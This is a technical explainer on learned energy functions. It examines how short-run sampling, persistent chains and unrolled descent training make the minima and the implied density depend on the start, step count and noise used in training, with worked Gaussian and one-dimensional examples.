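# Running a learned energy function past its training conditions, and the false minima this finds

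## What a learned energy is and how it is used

An energy-based model is a neural network that takes a candidate, such as an image or a filled-in Sudoku grid, and returns a single number called its energy. Training aims to make the energy low for good candidates and high for all others. To get an output, the user starts from a candidate, often random noise, and changes it in small steps that lower the energy. The idea and much of the vocabulary come from statistical physics, by way of the Hopfield network of 1982 and the Boltzmann machine. Today the network is usually deep, and recent versions solve puzzles and predict text as well as generate images.

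Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, trained such a network on photographs of celebrities' faces. During training, every run started from random noise and took 100 steps. After training, 100 steps from new noise produced realistic faces. On a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better, the model scored 23.0, compared with 32.7 for DCGAN, a well-known image generator. When the runs continued past 100 steps, the faces became oversaturated. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, found the same degradation in every earlier image energy they examined. The oversaturated images had much lower energy than real photographs, so they counted as better pictures by energy alone.

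How much this matters depends on what the energy is for.

### The function and its three uses

E(x) is the energy of a candidate x. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, which determine the shape of E. When the task is to answer a question, the energy becomes E(x, y), which measures how badly the answer y fits the input x, and the search changes only y. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) sets out this form and defines prediction as finding the y with the lowest energy. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that an ordinary network, which maps x straight to an answer f(x), is a special case whose energy is the squared distance between y and f(x). The only minimum of that energy is at y = f(x). A general learned energy can have many minima, and no formula gives their positions.

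One use of an energy is as an unnormalised density. The energy then defines a probability distribution,

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Z, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Energy differences become probability ratios, so a point whose energy is 10 units lower is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as dense. This is the most demanding use because the energy matters everywhere, including in regions that no one has looked at. A minimum's width matters as well as its depth, since a broad, shallow basin can hold more probability than a narrow, deep one. A single spurious minimum (a low-energy point that is not a good answer or a realistic example) can take nearly all the probability if it is deep or wide enough. Z must also be finite, which an arbitrary network over an unbounded space does not guarantee. The face model fails this test. Nijkamp and colleagues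 accepted this and gave up the energy as a description of faces, keeping only the 100-step procedure, which they called "a wrong sampler of a wrong model".

An energy can also serve as an objective to minimise, with the end of the search as the answer. This doesn't involve Z. Doubling E squares every probability ratio but leaves every minimum in place. LeCun and colleagues say that, for decisions, the correct answer must have the lowest energy, and the energies of other answers don't matter as long as they are higher. That assumes the search finds the global minimum. Gradient descent finds a nearby one, so in practice the minima it reaches from the starting points in use must be correct answers. A spurious minimum elsewhere matters only if a different starting point or run length leads descent to it.

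The remaining use of the energy is to choose among several candidates by keeping the one with the lowest energy. Only the order of the candidates' energies matters. If each candidate is the end point of a descent, good minima must have lower energy than the spurious minima that other descents reach. If the candidates come from another source, they need not be minima, but the energy must rank points that descent may never have visited. Energies can be compared only for the same input x. Their units are arbitrary, and the definition does not make an energy of −5 on one puzzle comparable with −5 on another.

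Recent systems use one network for more than one of these purposes. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, predict text by running several descents on an energy and keeping the lowest end point. Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, do the same for puzzles, with an energy over an internal state from which the network decodes the answer. They also stop a run once the slope of the energy is nearly flat. On a set of 422,786 hard Sudokus, a single run solved 99.4%, and the lowest-energy result of five runs solved 99.9%. A flat slope doesn't show that the answer is right, and Chen and colleagues note that runs may settle at spurious minima. Choosing the run with the lowest energy gave the right answer more often than choosing the most settled run. For these puzzles, then, a minimum's depth helps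 indicate whether its answer is correct, at least among the minima these runs reach.

### Moving on the energy

The plain descent update for an answer y is

y ← y − η ∇E(x, y).

The arrow means "replace by". The gradient ∇E, taken here with respect to y, points in the direction where the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it moves y downhill. The step size η sets how far y moves. Descent stops where the gradient is zero, normally at the bottom of the basin where it started.

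To draw samples from a density, one adds noise. Langevin dynamics uses the update

x ← x − η ∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ,

where ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise at every step. The noise lets a run climb out of a basin now and then, which descent alone cannot do. Many papers write ε²/2 for η, and the noise term is then simply ε ξ.

The factor √(2η) keeps the noise in the right proportion to the gradient, so that the distribution of x approaches p(x), which is proportional to exp(−E(x)), as the step size shrinks and the number of steps grows without limit. This holds under some regularity conditions mentioned in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021). p(x) is the steady state, meaning that once a correct sampler has reached it, further steps move individual samples but leave the distribution unchanged. A finite step size leaves a small error, which an accept-or-reject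 test after each step (the Metropolis-Hastings correction) removes.

Much published code does not use this proportion. If the noise has standard deviation s instead of √(2η), and the steps are small enough, the sampler's steady-state distribution is proportional to exp(−(2η/s²) E(x)). The code that Nijkamp and colleagues printed with their 2019 paper takes a full gradient step (η = 1) and adds noise with s = 0.01, so E(x) is multiplied by 20,000. Their sampler is a reasonable Langevin sampler for an energy 20,000 times as steep as the network's raw output, and for practical purposes it is gradient descent. When a method section says "Langevin", it helps to check the step size and noise level before treating the results as samples from exp(−E).

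How long a run needs to be depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps a sampler takes to reach the steady state, where its samples no longer depend on its starting point. The mixing time depends on both the energy and the sampler, so it changes with the step size and with every update to the weights. High barriers between basins make it enormously longer, because a run crosses them only when a rare streak of noise carries it over. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, measured the mixing time in a small, classic kind of energy model with one layer of visible units and one of hidden units. On images of handwritten digits, it was always rather large and grew during training, so a run length that is sufficient early in training can be far too short by the end.

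### The maximum-likelihood gradient

The standard way to fit a density is to choose the weights that make the training data as probable as possible. For one data point,

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

Write ∇θ for the gradient with respect to the weights. Automatic differentiation gives ∇θE(x) directly. The term in Z takes a few lines:

∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∇θ ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

= ∫ [exp(−E(x)) / Z] · (−∇θE(x)) dx

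= −(mean of ∇θE(x) over samples x from p).

The bracket in the middle line is p(x) itself, which turns the integral into an average over the model's own distribution. Taking the loss as the average of −log p(x) over the data gives

∇θ loss = (mean of ∇θE over the data) − (mean of ∇θE over samples from p).

A training step moves against this gradient, which lowers the energy at real examples and raises it at the model's own samples. The two effects cancel when the samples match the data.

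A batch of training examples supplies the data average. The other average needs samples from p, and there is no direct way to draw them. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so nobody can compute the integral Z over all images, and the network can only evaluate the energy of a candidate it is given. Langevin dynamics can still produce samples because it needs only the gradient of log p with respect to x, and Z drops out of that gradient because it does not depend on x. Each update of the weights then requires a full sampling run, and the formula is exact only if that run has reached the steady state. Practitioners usually stop much sooner and apply the formula anyway, which fits the energy to the points where the runs stopped.

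### Where the runs start

Since a run of affordable length may not forget its start, the choice of start shapes the result. Three schemes are common.

With noise starts, every run begins from a new random image. This method is simple, and the user can start runs in exactly the same way after training, but the starting images are far from realistic. In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues found that runs started from noise need about 20,000 steps per weight update to get near the steady state.

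Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts each sampling run at a training example and takes a few steps, sometimes only one. A few steps should be enough because real data should already resemble the steady state of a well-trained model. This assumption is false early in training, when the model is still poor.

Persistent starts continue from the end points of earlier runs. Because the weights change only a little at each update, an old end point is still roughly right for the new energy. A replay buffer stores many of these end points, and training picks from them at random. Nijkamp and colleagues stored 10,000 images and advanced 100 of them at each update, which let them cut the 20,000 steps to 500. Fewer steps are enough because they accumulate across updates. Over 10,000 updates, an average stored image is advanced about 100 times, for 50,000 steps in total,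 though the energy changes during that time.

Decelle and colleagues compared the three schemes by training three digit models with 10 sampling steps per update, changing only where the sampling started. They then sampled each model from random noise for between 10 and 100,000 steps. The model trained from data starts never produced a digit. The persistent model produced proper digits only after a very long run. The model trained from random starts produced digits after just 10 steps, the same number used in its training, but in much longer runs it produced far too many 1s. The usual summary statistic, the estimated likelihood of the training data, did not reveal these problems, since it was high for the model that never produced a digit and poor for the one that produced digits fastest.

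Unrolled training doesn't need samples from p. It takes a small, fixed number of descent steps from an initial guess, compares the final answer with the correct one, and backpropagates the error through the steps to the weights. Gladstone and colleagues train their text models this way. The method is not maximum likelihood, as Dai and Du stress, so it gives no reason to read exp(−E) as a probability.

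### The five parts of the training regime

The training regime of a learned energy is how training moved points on it, whichever training method was used. It has five parts: the starting points, the number of steps, the step size, the noise and the update rule. The update rule covers whatever else happens within a step, such as momentum, clipping, an accept-or-reject test or a projection back onto an allowed set. The table gives the regimes of three of the systems above.

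| Part | Short-run images, Nijkamp and colleagues 2019 | Long-run images, Nijkamp and colleagues 2020 | Puzzles, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | New uniform noise each time | 10,000 stored images, originally noise | Gaussian noise, then the end of the previous segment |
| Number of steps | 100 | 500 per weight update | Random in each segment |
| Step size η | 1 | About 0.0001 | Random in each segment |
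| Noise per step | 0.01 | 0.015 | Gaussian, fixed scale |
| Update rule | Gradient plus noise | Langevin | Rescale, add noise, descend, project onto a sphere |

None of these settings is stored in the energy function. Whoever loads the weights can change any of them, often without meaning to. Running for longer changes the number of steps. Polishing an answer from another program changes the starting points. Switching off the noise to get a cleaner result turns a sampler into a minimiser. Some settings also interact. Halving the step size without changing the noise doubles the effective temperature, so the run wanders more widely, even though using a smaller step seems more cautious.

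Running a learned energy outside its training conditions can also help. Chen and colleagues trained with four iterations, and accuracy on the Sudokus kept rising when they ran more, although the gains got smaller. The face model passed its training length at step 101. Both are learned energies run for longer than they were in training, and the definitions alone do not distinguish the two cases.

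## What training with short sampling runs fixes

The face model's pictures deteriorated after step 100, and the maximum-likelihood gradient suggests why. Training raises the energy only where the sampling runs stop, and runs much shorter than the mixing time don't reach the regions where the energy is lowest. This training determines where a run of a given length from a given start will end, and it shapes the positions and depths of the minima only as a side effect.

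### Energy balance and convergence

In the *Anatomy* paper, Nijkamp and colleagues describe each weight update along two axes. One is the energy balance between data and samples,

d = (mean energy of the data) − (mean energy of the samples).

When d is negative, the training images already have lower energy than the samples, and the update widens the gap, which the paper calls expansion. When d is positive, the samples have lower energy, and the update shrinks or reverses the gap (contraction). The other axis is convergence, which is how close the samples at that update are to the steady state of the current energy.

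A perfect model with a perfect sampler has d = 0, but so do many bad models. Nijkamp and colleagues found that d gets close to zero within a few network updates, whether or not the sampling converges. Since d is the natural quantity to plot as the training loss, a stable loss curve near zero is not evidence that the steady state is realistic.

The balance is stable because changes in the slope of the energy counteract it when it drifts. Expansion updates tend to make the energy steeper. The next runs then descend faster and end at lower energies, d turns positive, and contraction updates make the energy flatter again. In one training run analysed in the paper, d and the average slope rose and fell together within an update, but a low d tended to precede a steeper slope about three updates later. If this feedback fails, continued expansion makes the slope grow without limit, and continued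 contraction flattens the energy to a constant that contains no information about the data. The scoring network in a Wasserstein GAN, a kind of image generator, tends towards unlimited slope growth and needs an explicit bound on its slope.

This feedback doesn't depend on convergence, so a model can train stably and produce good pictures without its samples ever coming near the steady state. But the steady state, which is what the energy itself describes, is realistic only if the training samples are both realistic and close to the steady state. Nijkamp and colleagues report that training drifts away from the second condition unless the sampling noise is set carefully.

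### How the slope adjusts to the length of the run

The clearest case is training from noise starts with little or no noise in each step. Let R be the average distance between a noise image and a training image, L the number of steps in a run, and r the average distance that the gradient moves a sample in one step, which is η times the average size of ∇E. Nijkamp and colleagues found that training adjusts the slope until

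r × L ≈ R.

The feedback explains this. If the runs stop short of the images, their end points have higher energy than the data, and expansion steepens the slope. If they go past the images to even lower energies, contraction flattens it. The slope settles where L steps cover the distance from noise to data, and the paths are nearly straight.

Doubling the run length L and training again doesn't improve mixing or bring the runs closer to the steady state. Training halves the slope, so the runs cover the same distance in steps half as long. The paper reports similar non-convergent results for any L from 100 upwards when the noise is off or very low.

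A table in the 2019 paper by Nijkamp and colleagues can be used to check the rule. They trained six models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with runs of 5 to 100 steps. The average gradient size fell from 7.78 with 5 steps to 0.49 with 100. Their step size was 1, so the path length is the gradient size times the number of steps. It stays between about 39 and 49 while the number of steps grows twentyfold, which is close to a rough estimate of R. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, uniform noise has a variance of 1/3 and the photographs have a variance of about 1/4, so the typical distance over 3,072 numbers is √(3,072 × 0.58), or about 42. The random part of the steps has little effect, because noise of 0.01 per number adds up to a displacement of only about 5.5 over 100 steps.

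The same figures show that the drop in energy along a sampling path mostly reflects the number of sampling steps used in training. On a nearly straight path, the total drop is roughly the average slope times the distance. That comes to about 300 for the 5-step model and 24 for the 100-step model, although both learned from the same photographs. These values are far too different to both be accurate log-probability ratios.

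Training with more sampling steps improved the generated images. The gap between generated and real images, on the measure used for the faces, fell from 213 with 5 steps to 64 with 100. Some of this improvement may come from differences in noise, because the shorter runs needed more noise on the training images to keep training stable. Still, longer sampling runs during training can be worth the extra computation for image generation, even when they bring the sampler no closer to convergence.

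Other starts fail differently when the noise is low. A run that begins at a training image and follows the gradient almost always ends with lower energy than the image, so contraction dominates and the energy goes flat. Persistent starts look promising at first, but lead to the same result once low-energy samples become easy to find. Earlier researchers who used persistent starts avoided the collapse by adding a Gaussian term to the model or restarting some runs from noise. Nijkamp and colleagues think these researchers did not recognise why the measures were necessary. With enough noise in each step, the slope balances the noise instead of R/L, and adding steps then does improve mixing.

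### The same energy in two dimensions

Nijkamp and colleagues plotted the learned density next to the true one for two toy distributions in two dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 0.15 in its narrowest direction. For each distribution, they trained a short-run model with 100 sampling steps from noise starts and ε = 0.01, and a convergent model with 500 sampling steps from persistent starts and ε = 0.125. In the notation where η = ε²/2, the step sizes are 0.00005 and about 0.0078.

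The end points of the short runs followed the true distributions well, but the density exp(−E) of the same models was sharply concentrated in a small part of the region that the data occupy. The convergent models learned densities close to the true ones. The paper attributes the oversaturated images of long runs to the same sharp concentration in higher dimensions.

The step sizes explain much of this. To move a sample by one unit in 100 steps of size 0.00005, the gradient has to average 200. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.15 has a slope of 6.7 one standard deviation from its centre and 44 one unit away. The noise spreads a sample by only 0.1 over the whole run, less than the narrowest width of the data. Samples can therefore reach the data in time only if the energy is much too steep, and exp(−E) is then concentrated where the energy is lowest. In the convergent models, the noise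 of a single step is almost as wide as the data in their narrowest direction, so the energy has to balance that noise.

### Why the start and run length end up in the energy

A system with just two states, a and b, shows the effect exactly. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation*, use it to introduce a method for training energies for a fixed number of steps. The target gives each state a probability of one half. The sampler starts at a, proposes a switch with probability 3/4 at each step, and accepts or rejects it by the Metropolis-Hastings rule. The correct energy is the same for both states, so the sampler accepts every switch and is at b after one step with probability 3/4, which is too high. Raising the energy of b by log(3/2) lowers the acceptance rate to 2/3. The probability of b after one step is now 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as desired,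 but in the steady state it is 2/5. For any number of steps k it is

P(b after k steps) = 2/5 − (2/5) × (−1/4)^k.

This gives 0.5 after one step, 0.375 after two and 0.406 after three, and the values then converge to 0.4. At k = 1, the second term adds 1/10, which cancels the error in the steady state.

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, show that the same cancellation occurs in general. Take a sampler on a finite set of states that can get from any state to any other and satisfies detailed balance, meaning that in the steady state the traffic between any two states is equal in both directions. Its distribution after a sampling time k is

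p(k) = p + Σ cᵢ exp(−k|λᵢ|) uᵢ.

Here p is the steady state. Each uᵢ is a pattern of excess and missing probability that sums to zero, |λᵢ| is how fast it fades, and cᵢ is how much of it the starting distribution contains. The pattern that fades slowest sets the mixing time, 1/|λ₁|. When k is much longer than that, the sum has faded, leaving p.

Exact maximum likelihood needs the mean of ∇θE over p. Short-run training uses its mean over p(k) instead, and the weights stop changing when that mean equals the mean over the data. At the end of training, then,

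data mean = steady-state mean + remainder from the start.

Training controls only the total on the right. If the remainder is large, the steady state must be wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Under the resulting theorem, a model whose training reaches a fixed point reproduces the data's mean of ∇θE, provided that its samples come from the same update rule, starting distribution and run length as in training. With a different start or run length, the mismatch is the new remainder minus the one from training. In a very long run, the new remainder vanishes but the one from training stays, so the mismatch is small only if the training runs were already long compared with the mixing time.

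The part of this result about matching nearly restates what it means for training to stop, and it doesn't depend on the decaying patterns. Those patterns determine how large the error is when someone changes the regime. Another run length might match one statistic by coincidence, but training gives no reason to expect it.

Real training rarely reaches an exact fixed point, and a second theorem covers this case. If a gradient of size δ remains, the sample means under the training regime differ from the data means by δ. When δ is small enough, each statistic has zero error at some other run length. That length differs between statistics and moves towards the training length as training proceeds. An early checkpoint may therefore look best at a length other than its training length, and which length looks best depends on the measure of quality.

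Agoritsas and colleagues checked the prediction on a convolutional network with the design and settings from the *Anatomy* paper. They trained it on CIFAR-10 using 150 sampling steps from random starts, and the images it generated scored best at 150 steps.

Another of their experiments shows that a model can produce good samples even when its learned energy is poor. The data came from a known physical model, a 7 by 7 grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down and interact only with their neighbours. The learned energy had one weight for each pair of spins, so Agoritsas and colleagues could compare the weights with the true values. Models trained with five sampling steps produced their best samples after five steps. Models trained with a single step produced samples as good as those from models trained with 50, judged by correlations between pairs of spins, correlations among four spins,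 and how well the samples compressed. But the single-step models had very poor weights, which could not be detected from the quality of their samples. Models trained with two or more steps captured important features of the true interactions, so a non-convergent energy can still be useful as a description of its data.

### The Gaussian case worked through

We can calculate the effect in full for a Gaussian. Let x be a single number, and let the data have mean 0 and variance c. The energy is E(x) = ½Jx², where the stiffness J is the only weight. The density exp(−E) is then a Gaussian with variance 1/J, so the correct value of J is 1/c.

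Sample with Langevin dynamics in very small steps, and let the sampling time k be the number of steps times η. Write m(k) for the variance of x at time k, with m(0) = v. In one small step, the pull towards zero multiplies x by 1 − ηJ, which lowers the variance by about 2ηJm, and the noise adds 2η. This gives

dm/dk = 2 − 2Jm,

and the solution is

m(k) = v exp(−2Jk) + (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J.

The derivative of the energy with respect to J is x²/2, so training stops changing J when the variance of the samples equals that of the data, m(k) = c. Rearranged, the condition is

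c − v exp(−2Jk) = (1 − exp(−2Jk))/J.

It helps to write w for exp(−2Jk), the share of the starting variance that is left at time k. The condition becomes

c = w × v + (1 − w) × (1/J).

The data variance is a weighted average of the starting variance and the steady-state variance, so it lies between them. The steady state is therefore too narrow if the runs start wider than the data, and too wide if they start narrower. It is correct for every run length only when the runs start with the variance of the data.

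For c = 1, v = 4 and k = 0.5, the solution is J ≈ 1.96, nearly twice the correct stiffness. At the end of a training run, at time 0.5, the variance is exactly 1, which is correct, but 0.56 of it is left over from the start. In a run twice as long, the variance falls to 0.58, and it eventually settles at 0.51, about half the correct value. This error occurs even though the sampler has lost 86% of the starting variance by the end of a training run.

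If every run starts at zero (v = 0), with c = 1 and k = 0.6, the stiffness is about 0.314. The variance is 1 at time 0.6, grows to about 1.69 if the run is twice as long, and eventually levels off at about 3.19.

With still shorter runs from zero, no valid density exists. On a flat energy, noise alone spreads the samples to a variance of 2k. If k = 0.5, this variance is 1 and training ends with J = 0. If k is smaller, noise can't spread the samples far enough, so the energy has to push them outwards. J is then negative, the energy falls without limit on both sides, and Z is infinite. In general, a valid density requires k > (c − v)/2. Agoritsas and colleagues describe training below this bound as divergent, but the equation still has a solution there. For k = 0.4, the solution is J ≈ −0.54, and a run from zero along this energy has exactly the right variance at time 0.4. At ten times the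 training length, its variance is about 136.

The Gaussian also connects the theorem to the distance rule for images. The table gives the solution for c = 1 and v = 4 at several run lengths.

| Training time k | Learned stiffness J (correct value 1) | Share of starting variance left at time k | Steady-state variance (correct value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.9 | 25% | 0.014 |
| 0.02 | 35.2 | 24% | 0.028 |
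| 0.5 | 1.96 | 14% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1.5% | 0.95 |

Doubling the run length from 0.01 to 0.02 halves the stiffness but leaves the run almost as far from mixing as before. Noise contributes almost nothing in such short runs, so the pull only has to shrink the starting variance from 4 to about 1 in the available time. Low noise has the same effect in the image networks. Once the run is long enough for noise to contribute much of the final variance, the stiffness approaches its correct value and longer training runs get closer to mixing.

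With more than one dimension, each principal direction of the data has its own stiffness and its own remainder, so one model can be too stiff in some directions and too soft in others. If the starting points are correlated between directions, as they are in contrastive divergence, training can also tilt the learned directions away from those of the data. Training needs more weight updates to settle as k falls, so very short runs save less computation than the number of steps alone suggests.

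### Keeping the run and discarding the energy

Nijkamp and colleagues (2019) treat the sampling procedure itself as the model. One can think of it as a generator network with K layers, one for each sampling step, that all use the same weights. The energy only guides the run towards a steady state, which the run never reaches.

They defend this as moment matching, a classical way of fitting a distribution by making chosen averages agree with the data. In the simplest version, the features h(x) are fixed, such as the responses of a set of image filters, and training sets only the weights θ in the energy E(x) = −θ · h(x). The derivative of the energy with respect to θ is −h(x), so short-run training stops when the average features of its output equal those of the data. Exact maximum likelihood imposes the same condition on the steady state. Both procedures therefore match the data's average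 features, although the resulting distributions may differ.

Among all the distributions with those averages, the maximum-likelihood fit has the highest entropy, so it is the most spread out. The paper shows that the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the short-run output to this fit, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, equals the fit's entropy minus the output's. This is an argument for starting from uniform noise, which has the highest entropy of any start. The steady state of the short-run energy, by contrast, generally does not match those averages.

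I think the argument justifies using the procedure as a generator, as long as nobody changes the regime.

The fit holds for the exact start, steps and noise that training used. Nijkamp and colleagues note that a stopping rule may set the run length instead of a fixed number of steps, though by the same reasoning training would have to use the same rule.

The procedure can also do things that a converged sampler cannot. Because the runs don't mix, each picture depends on the noise it started from. Blending two noise images gives a smooth series of faces between the two results, and a given photograph can be reconstructed by searching for the noise that leads to it. On faces held out of training, these reconstructions had a mean squared error of 0.0271 per pixel, compared with 0.0359 for DCGAN.

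The guarantee covers only averages of the listed features over many outputs, so individual pictures can still be bad, and features outside the list can still be wrong. In a deep network the matched features are ∇θE, which changes with the weights, so nobody chooses them in advance. The classical theory of such estimators also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the data exactly, which Nijkamp and colleagues concede can never be assumed in practice. The argument also doesn't support other uses of the energy, such as ranking two photographs, flagging an unusual one, refining another program's output or continuing sampling to step 200.

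The paper also recommends making K as large as the budget allows, reasoning that a longer run ends closer to the steady state. This holds for fixed weights, but in training the weights readjust, and by the distance rule from the *Anatomy* paper, the extra steps don't improve mixing at low noise. The paper presents the short run as a useful generator, but its stated ultimate aim is still to learn valid energies.

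Even when the true energy is available, an energy that is wrong in the steady state can give more accurate samples in short runs. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on twelve systems of six or eight binary variables, small enough to compute every probability exactly. They compared the true energy with energies trained for runs of 4, 8 or 16 steps. The trained energies gave more accurate output in all 36 combinations of system and run length, judged by the median over repeated training. For the first six systems, the median error at 16 steps was 0.089 with the true energy and 0.030 with the trained energies, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

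Part of the gain came from making the energy steeper. When Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the true energy by whichever constant worked best, the median constant for these six systems was about 9 at 4 steps and 1.2 at 16. As with the CIFAR-10 models, shorter runs needed steeper energies. Beyond 64 steps, energies trained for the longer length did worse than the true energy, although the same family of functions contained nearly perfect solutions. The results show that the best energy for a short run can differ from the correct one, but they don't measure maximum-likelihood training, because the method trains the energy using a classifier that compares finished samples with data.

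### Persistent chains that move too slowly

The theorems for short runs assume that every run starts from the same distribution. Persistent chains break this assumption because each run continues from where an earlier one stopped. *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues, 2026) develops a solvable theory for this case. A candidate x is a list of N numbers whose squares add up to N, so it lies on a sphere. The energy is −½ xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix of weights. Each eigenvector of W is a direction on the sphere, and the larger its eigenvalue, the lower the energy in that direction.

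In the theory, the weights and a persistent chain change at the same time, and a rate ν sets how much sampling is done per weight update. If ν is very large, the chain keeps up with the changing energy and training reaches the correct result. If ν is below a critical value, training settles on a different result. With weak enough weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights), a correctly trained model would produce samples concentrated along the main direction of the data. The slow chain's samples never concentrate there, so the gradient stays wrong and the final model is biased, however long training continues.

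The mechanism resembles the feedback in image models, but with a delay. The data strengthen their main direction at every update, and only samples that lie along this direction counteract that. A slow chain produces such samples late, and in the meantime the eigenvalue grows past its correct value. Tulinski and colleagues tracked this in a model that learned from two examples drawn from a known distribution. With slow sampling, the model's divergence from the known distribution fell almost to the level of correct training, then rose and settled higher. Stopping early helped in this case, and the estimated best stopping time did not depend on ν. With fast sampling, stopping early did not help.

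This kind of failure is harder to notice than the one in the Gaussian example because a sphere is bounded, so Z is always finite and the biased energy still defines a proper density. The effects depend on the spherical constraint, and Tulinski and colleagues say they would not occur in an ordinary Gaussian model. Their derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, but simulations of finite systems agree with it.

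They also looked for the effects in Potts models, Boltzmann machines whose variables take several values, trained on protein sequences. Slower sampling again made the strongest weight directions overshoot and left them less well aligned with the data. The agreement with the theory is qualitative, and the theory doesn't give a critical sampling rate for a deep network. Still, the result means that carrying samples over between updates in a replay buffer is not enough to make training convergent, because the chains also have to move fast enough to keep up with the weights.

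## What training through a few descent steps fixes

Short-run sampling can only compare averages during training, because no single run has a correct output. In unrolled training, each input has a known answer, such as the solution of a Sudoku or the next word of a text, so every run can be checked separately. A low error means that the run is at the right answer when it stops, but the energy may not have a minimum there.

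### The algorithm

Gladstone and colleagues train their Energy-Based Transformers as follows, for an input x with correct answer y*:

1. Draw a random start y₀ from a standard Gaussian.
2. Take K descent steps, yₖ₊₁ = yₖ − η ∇E(x, yₖ).
3. Compute a loss between the end point y_K and y*. For text this is cross-entropy, and for image denoising it is the squared error.
4. Backpropagate the loss through the descent steps to the weights θ, and update the weights.

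The last item needs second derivatives, because each step already contains a gradient. Differentiating one step with respect to the weights gives

∂yₖ₊₁/∂θ = (I − η ∇²E) ∂yₖ/∂θ − η ∂(∇E)/∂θ.

Here I is the identity matrix, and ∇²E (the Hessian) is the matrix of second derivatives of the energy with respect to y, taken at yₖ. The last term is the direct effect of the weights on the slope at this step. The term before it carries forward their effect on earlier steps. A text prediction has 50,277 entries, one for each item in the vocabulary, so its Hessian would have about 2.5 billion entries. Backpropagation uses only the product of the Hessian with a vector, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training with two descent steps takes 6.66 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size.

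The loss does not include the value of the energy. It compares only the end point, y_K, with the answer, and y_K depends only on the slopes at y₀ to y_K₋₁. Training therefore never evaluates the slope at y_K itself.

The paper describes prediction as minimising the energy until convergence, but its experiments on how performance grows with model size and data used two descent steps (K = 2). The models meant for longer runs used two or three, chosen at random. Training became unstable with more steps, and Gladstone and colleagues did not get past three. The two-step models also receive the step number as an input, so each step descends on a different function. A third step would need a step number that the network never saw in training.

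### Where the method comes from

*Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2015) proposed predicting structured outputs, such as a set of labels, by approximate gradient descent on a deep network's energy. The first training method for these networks searched for wrong answers whose energy was too low, then raised that energy. If the search missed such an answer, training did not correct its energy. In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks* (2017), Belanger, Yang and McCallum replaced the search with backpropagation through the descent steps, an approach they credit to a 2012 paper by Justin Domke.

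Belanger and colleagues started their runs from the prediction of an ordinary network instead of from noise. In removing noise from depth images, they scored 40.4 decibels on the standard quality measure, compared with 36.3 for an earlier unrolled system. Energies trained with three steps did better than those trained with 20, which often made the images too smooth. They found it important to use the same number of steps in training and testing. They also conceded that with so few steps it is no longer clear that the procedure minimises the energy, but accepted this as long as the predictions are accurate. *Energy-based models for inverse imaging problems* (2025) notes that some imaging methods also learn the best time to stop.

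Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, applied unrolled training to algorithmic tasks such as adding vectors and finding shortest paths. They trained with five steps from random starts. Because five steps may end far from the minimum, they warned that running more steps might make the answers worse, and they added a replay buffer to counter this. In their tests, the error kept falling after step five, and a model trained on graphs of up to 10 nodes could handle graphs of 30.

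Two years later, Du, Mao and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion*, dropped the unrolling because it was slow and unstable. They added random noise ε to the correct answer and trained the slope at the noisy point to equal the noise, with the loss

‖∇E(x, y* + ε) − ε‖².

This supervises the slope on all sides of the answer. It still doesn't make the answer the global minimum, as they point out, so they added a second loss that trains the model to give the correct answer a lower energy than a corrupted copy. The newer systems by Gladstone et al. and Chen et al. went back to backpropagating through the descent.

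### One dimension, two steps

Let the answer be a single number, and let the energy be

E(y) = (a/2)(y − m)².

The network can learn the curvature a and the position m of the minimum. The slope is a(y − m), so each step multiplies the distance to m by 1 − ηa. After K steps from a start at 0, the run is at

y_K = m(1 − (1 − ηa)^K).

Suppose the correct answer is 3, K is 2 and ηa is 0.5. Then y₂ = 0.75m, so the loss is zero when m = 4. The run starts at 0, moves to 2, and reaches the correct answer of 3 at step 2. Further steps take it to 3.5 and 3.75, and it converges to 4. Training doesn't correct these later errors because the loss measures only the error at step 2.

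If the curvature is also free, training has one equation for two unknowns. Each row of the table has zero loss after two steps.

| ηa | Position m | Run from 0, steps 1 to 4 | Where the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.8 | 1.6, 3, 4.3, 5.4 | 15.8 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6, 3, 4.5, 3.75 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 (a maximum) | 1, 3, 7, 15 | Nowhere, it grows without limit |

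In the last row, the energy is an upside-down parabola. The run moves away from the top, happens to be at 3 after two steps, and never stops. This resembles the very short sampling runs on a Gaussian, where training could produce a negative stiffness and no valid density.

### When the fit forces the right minimum

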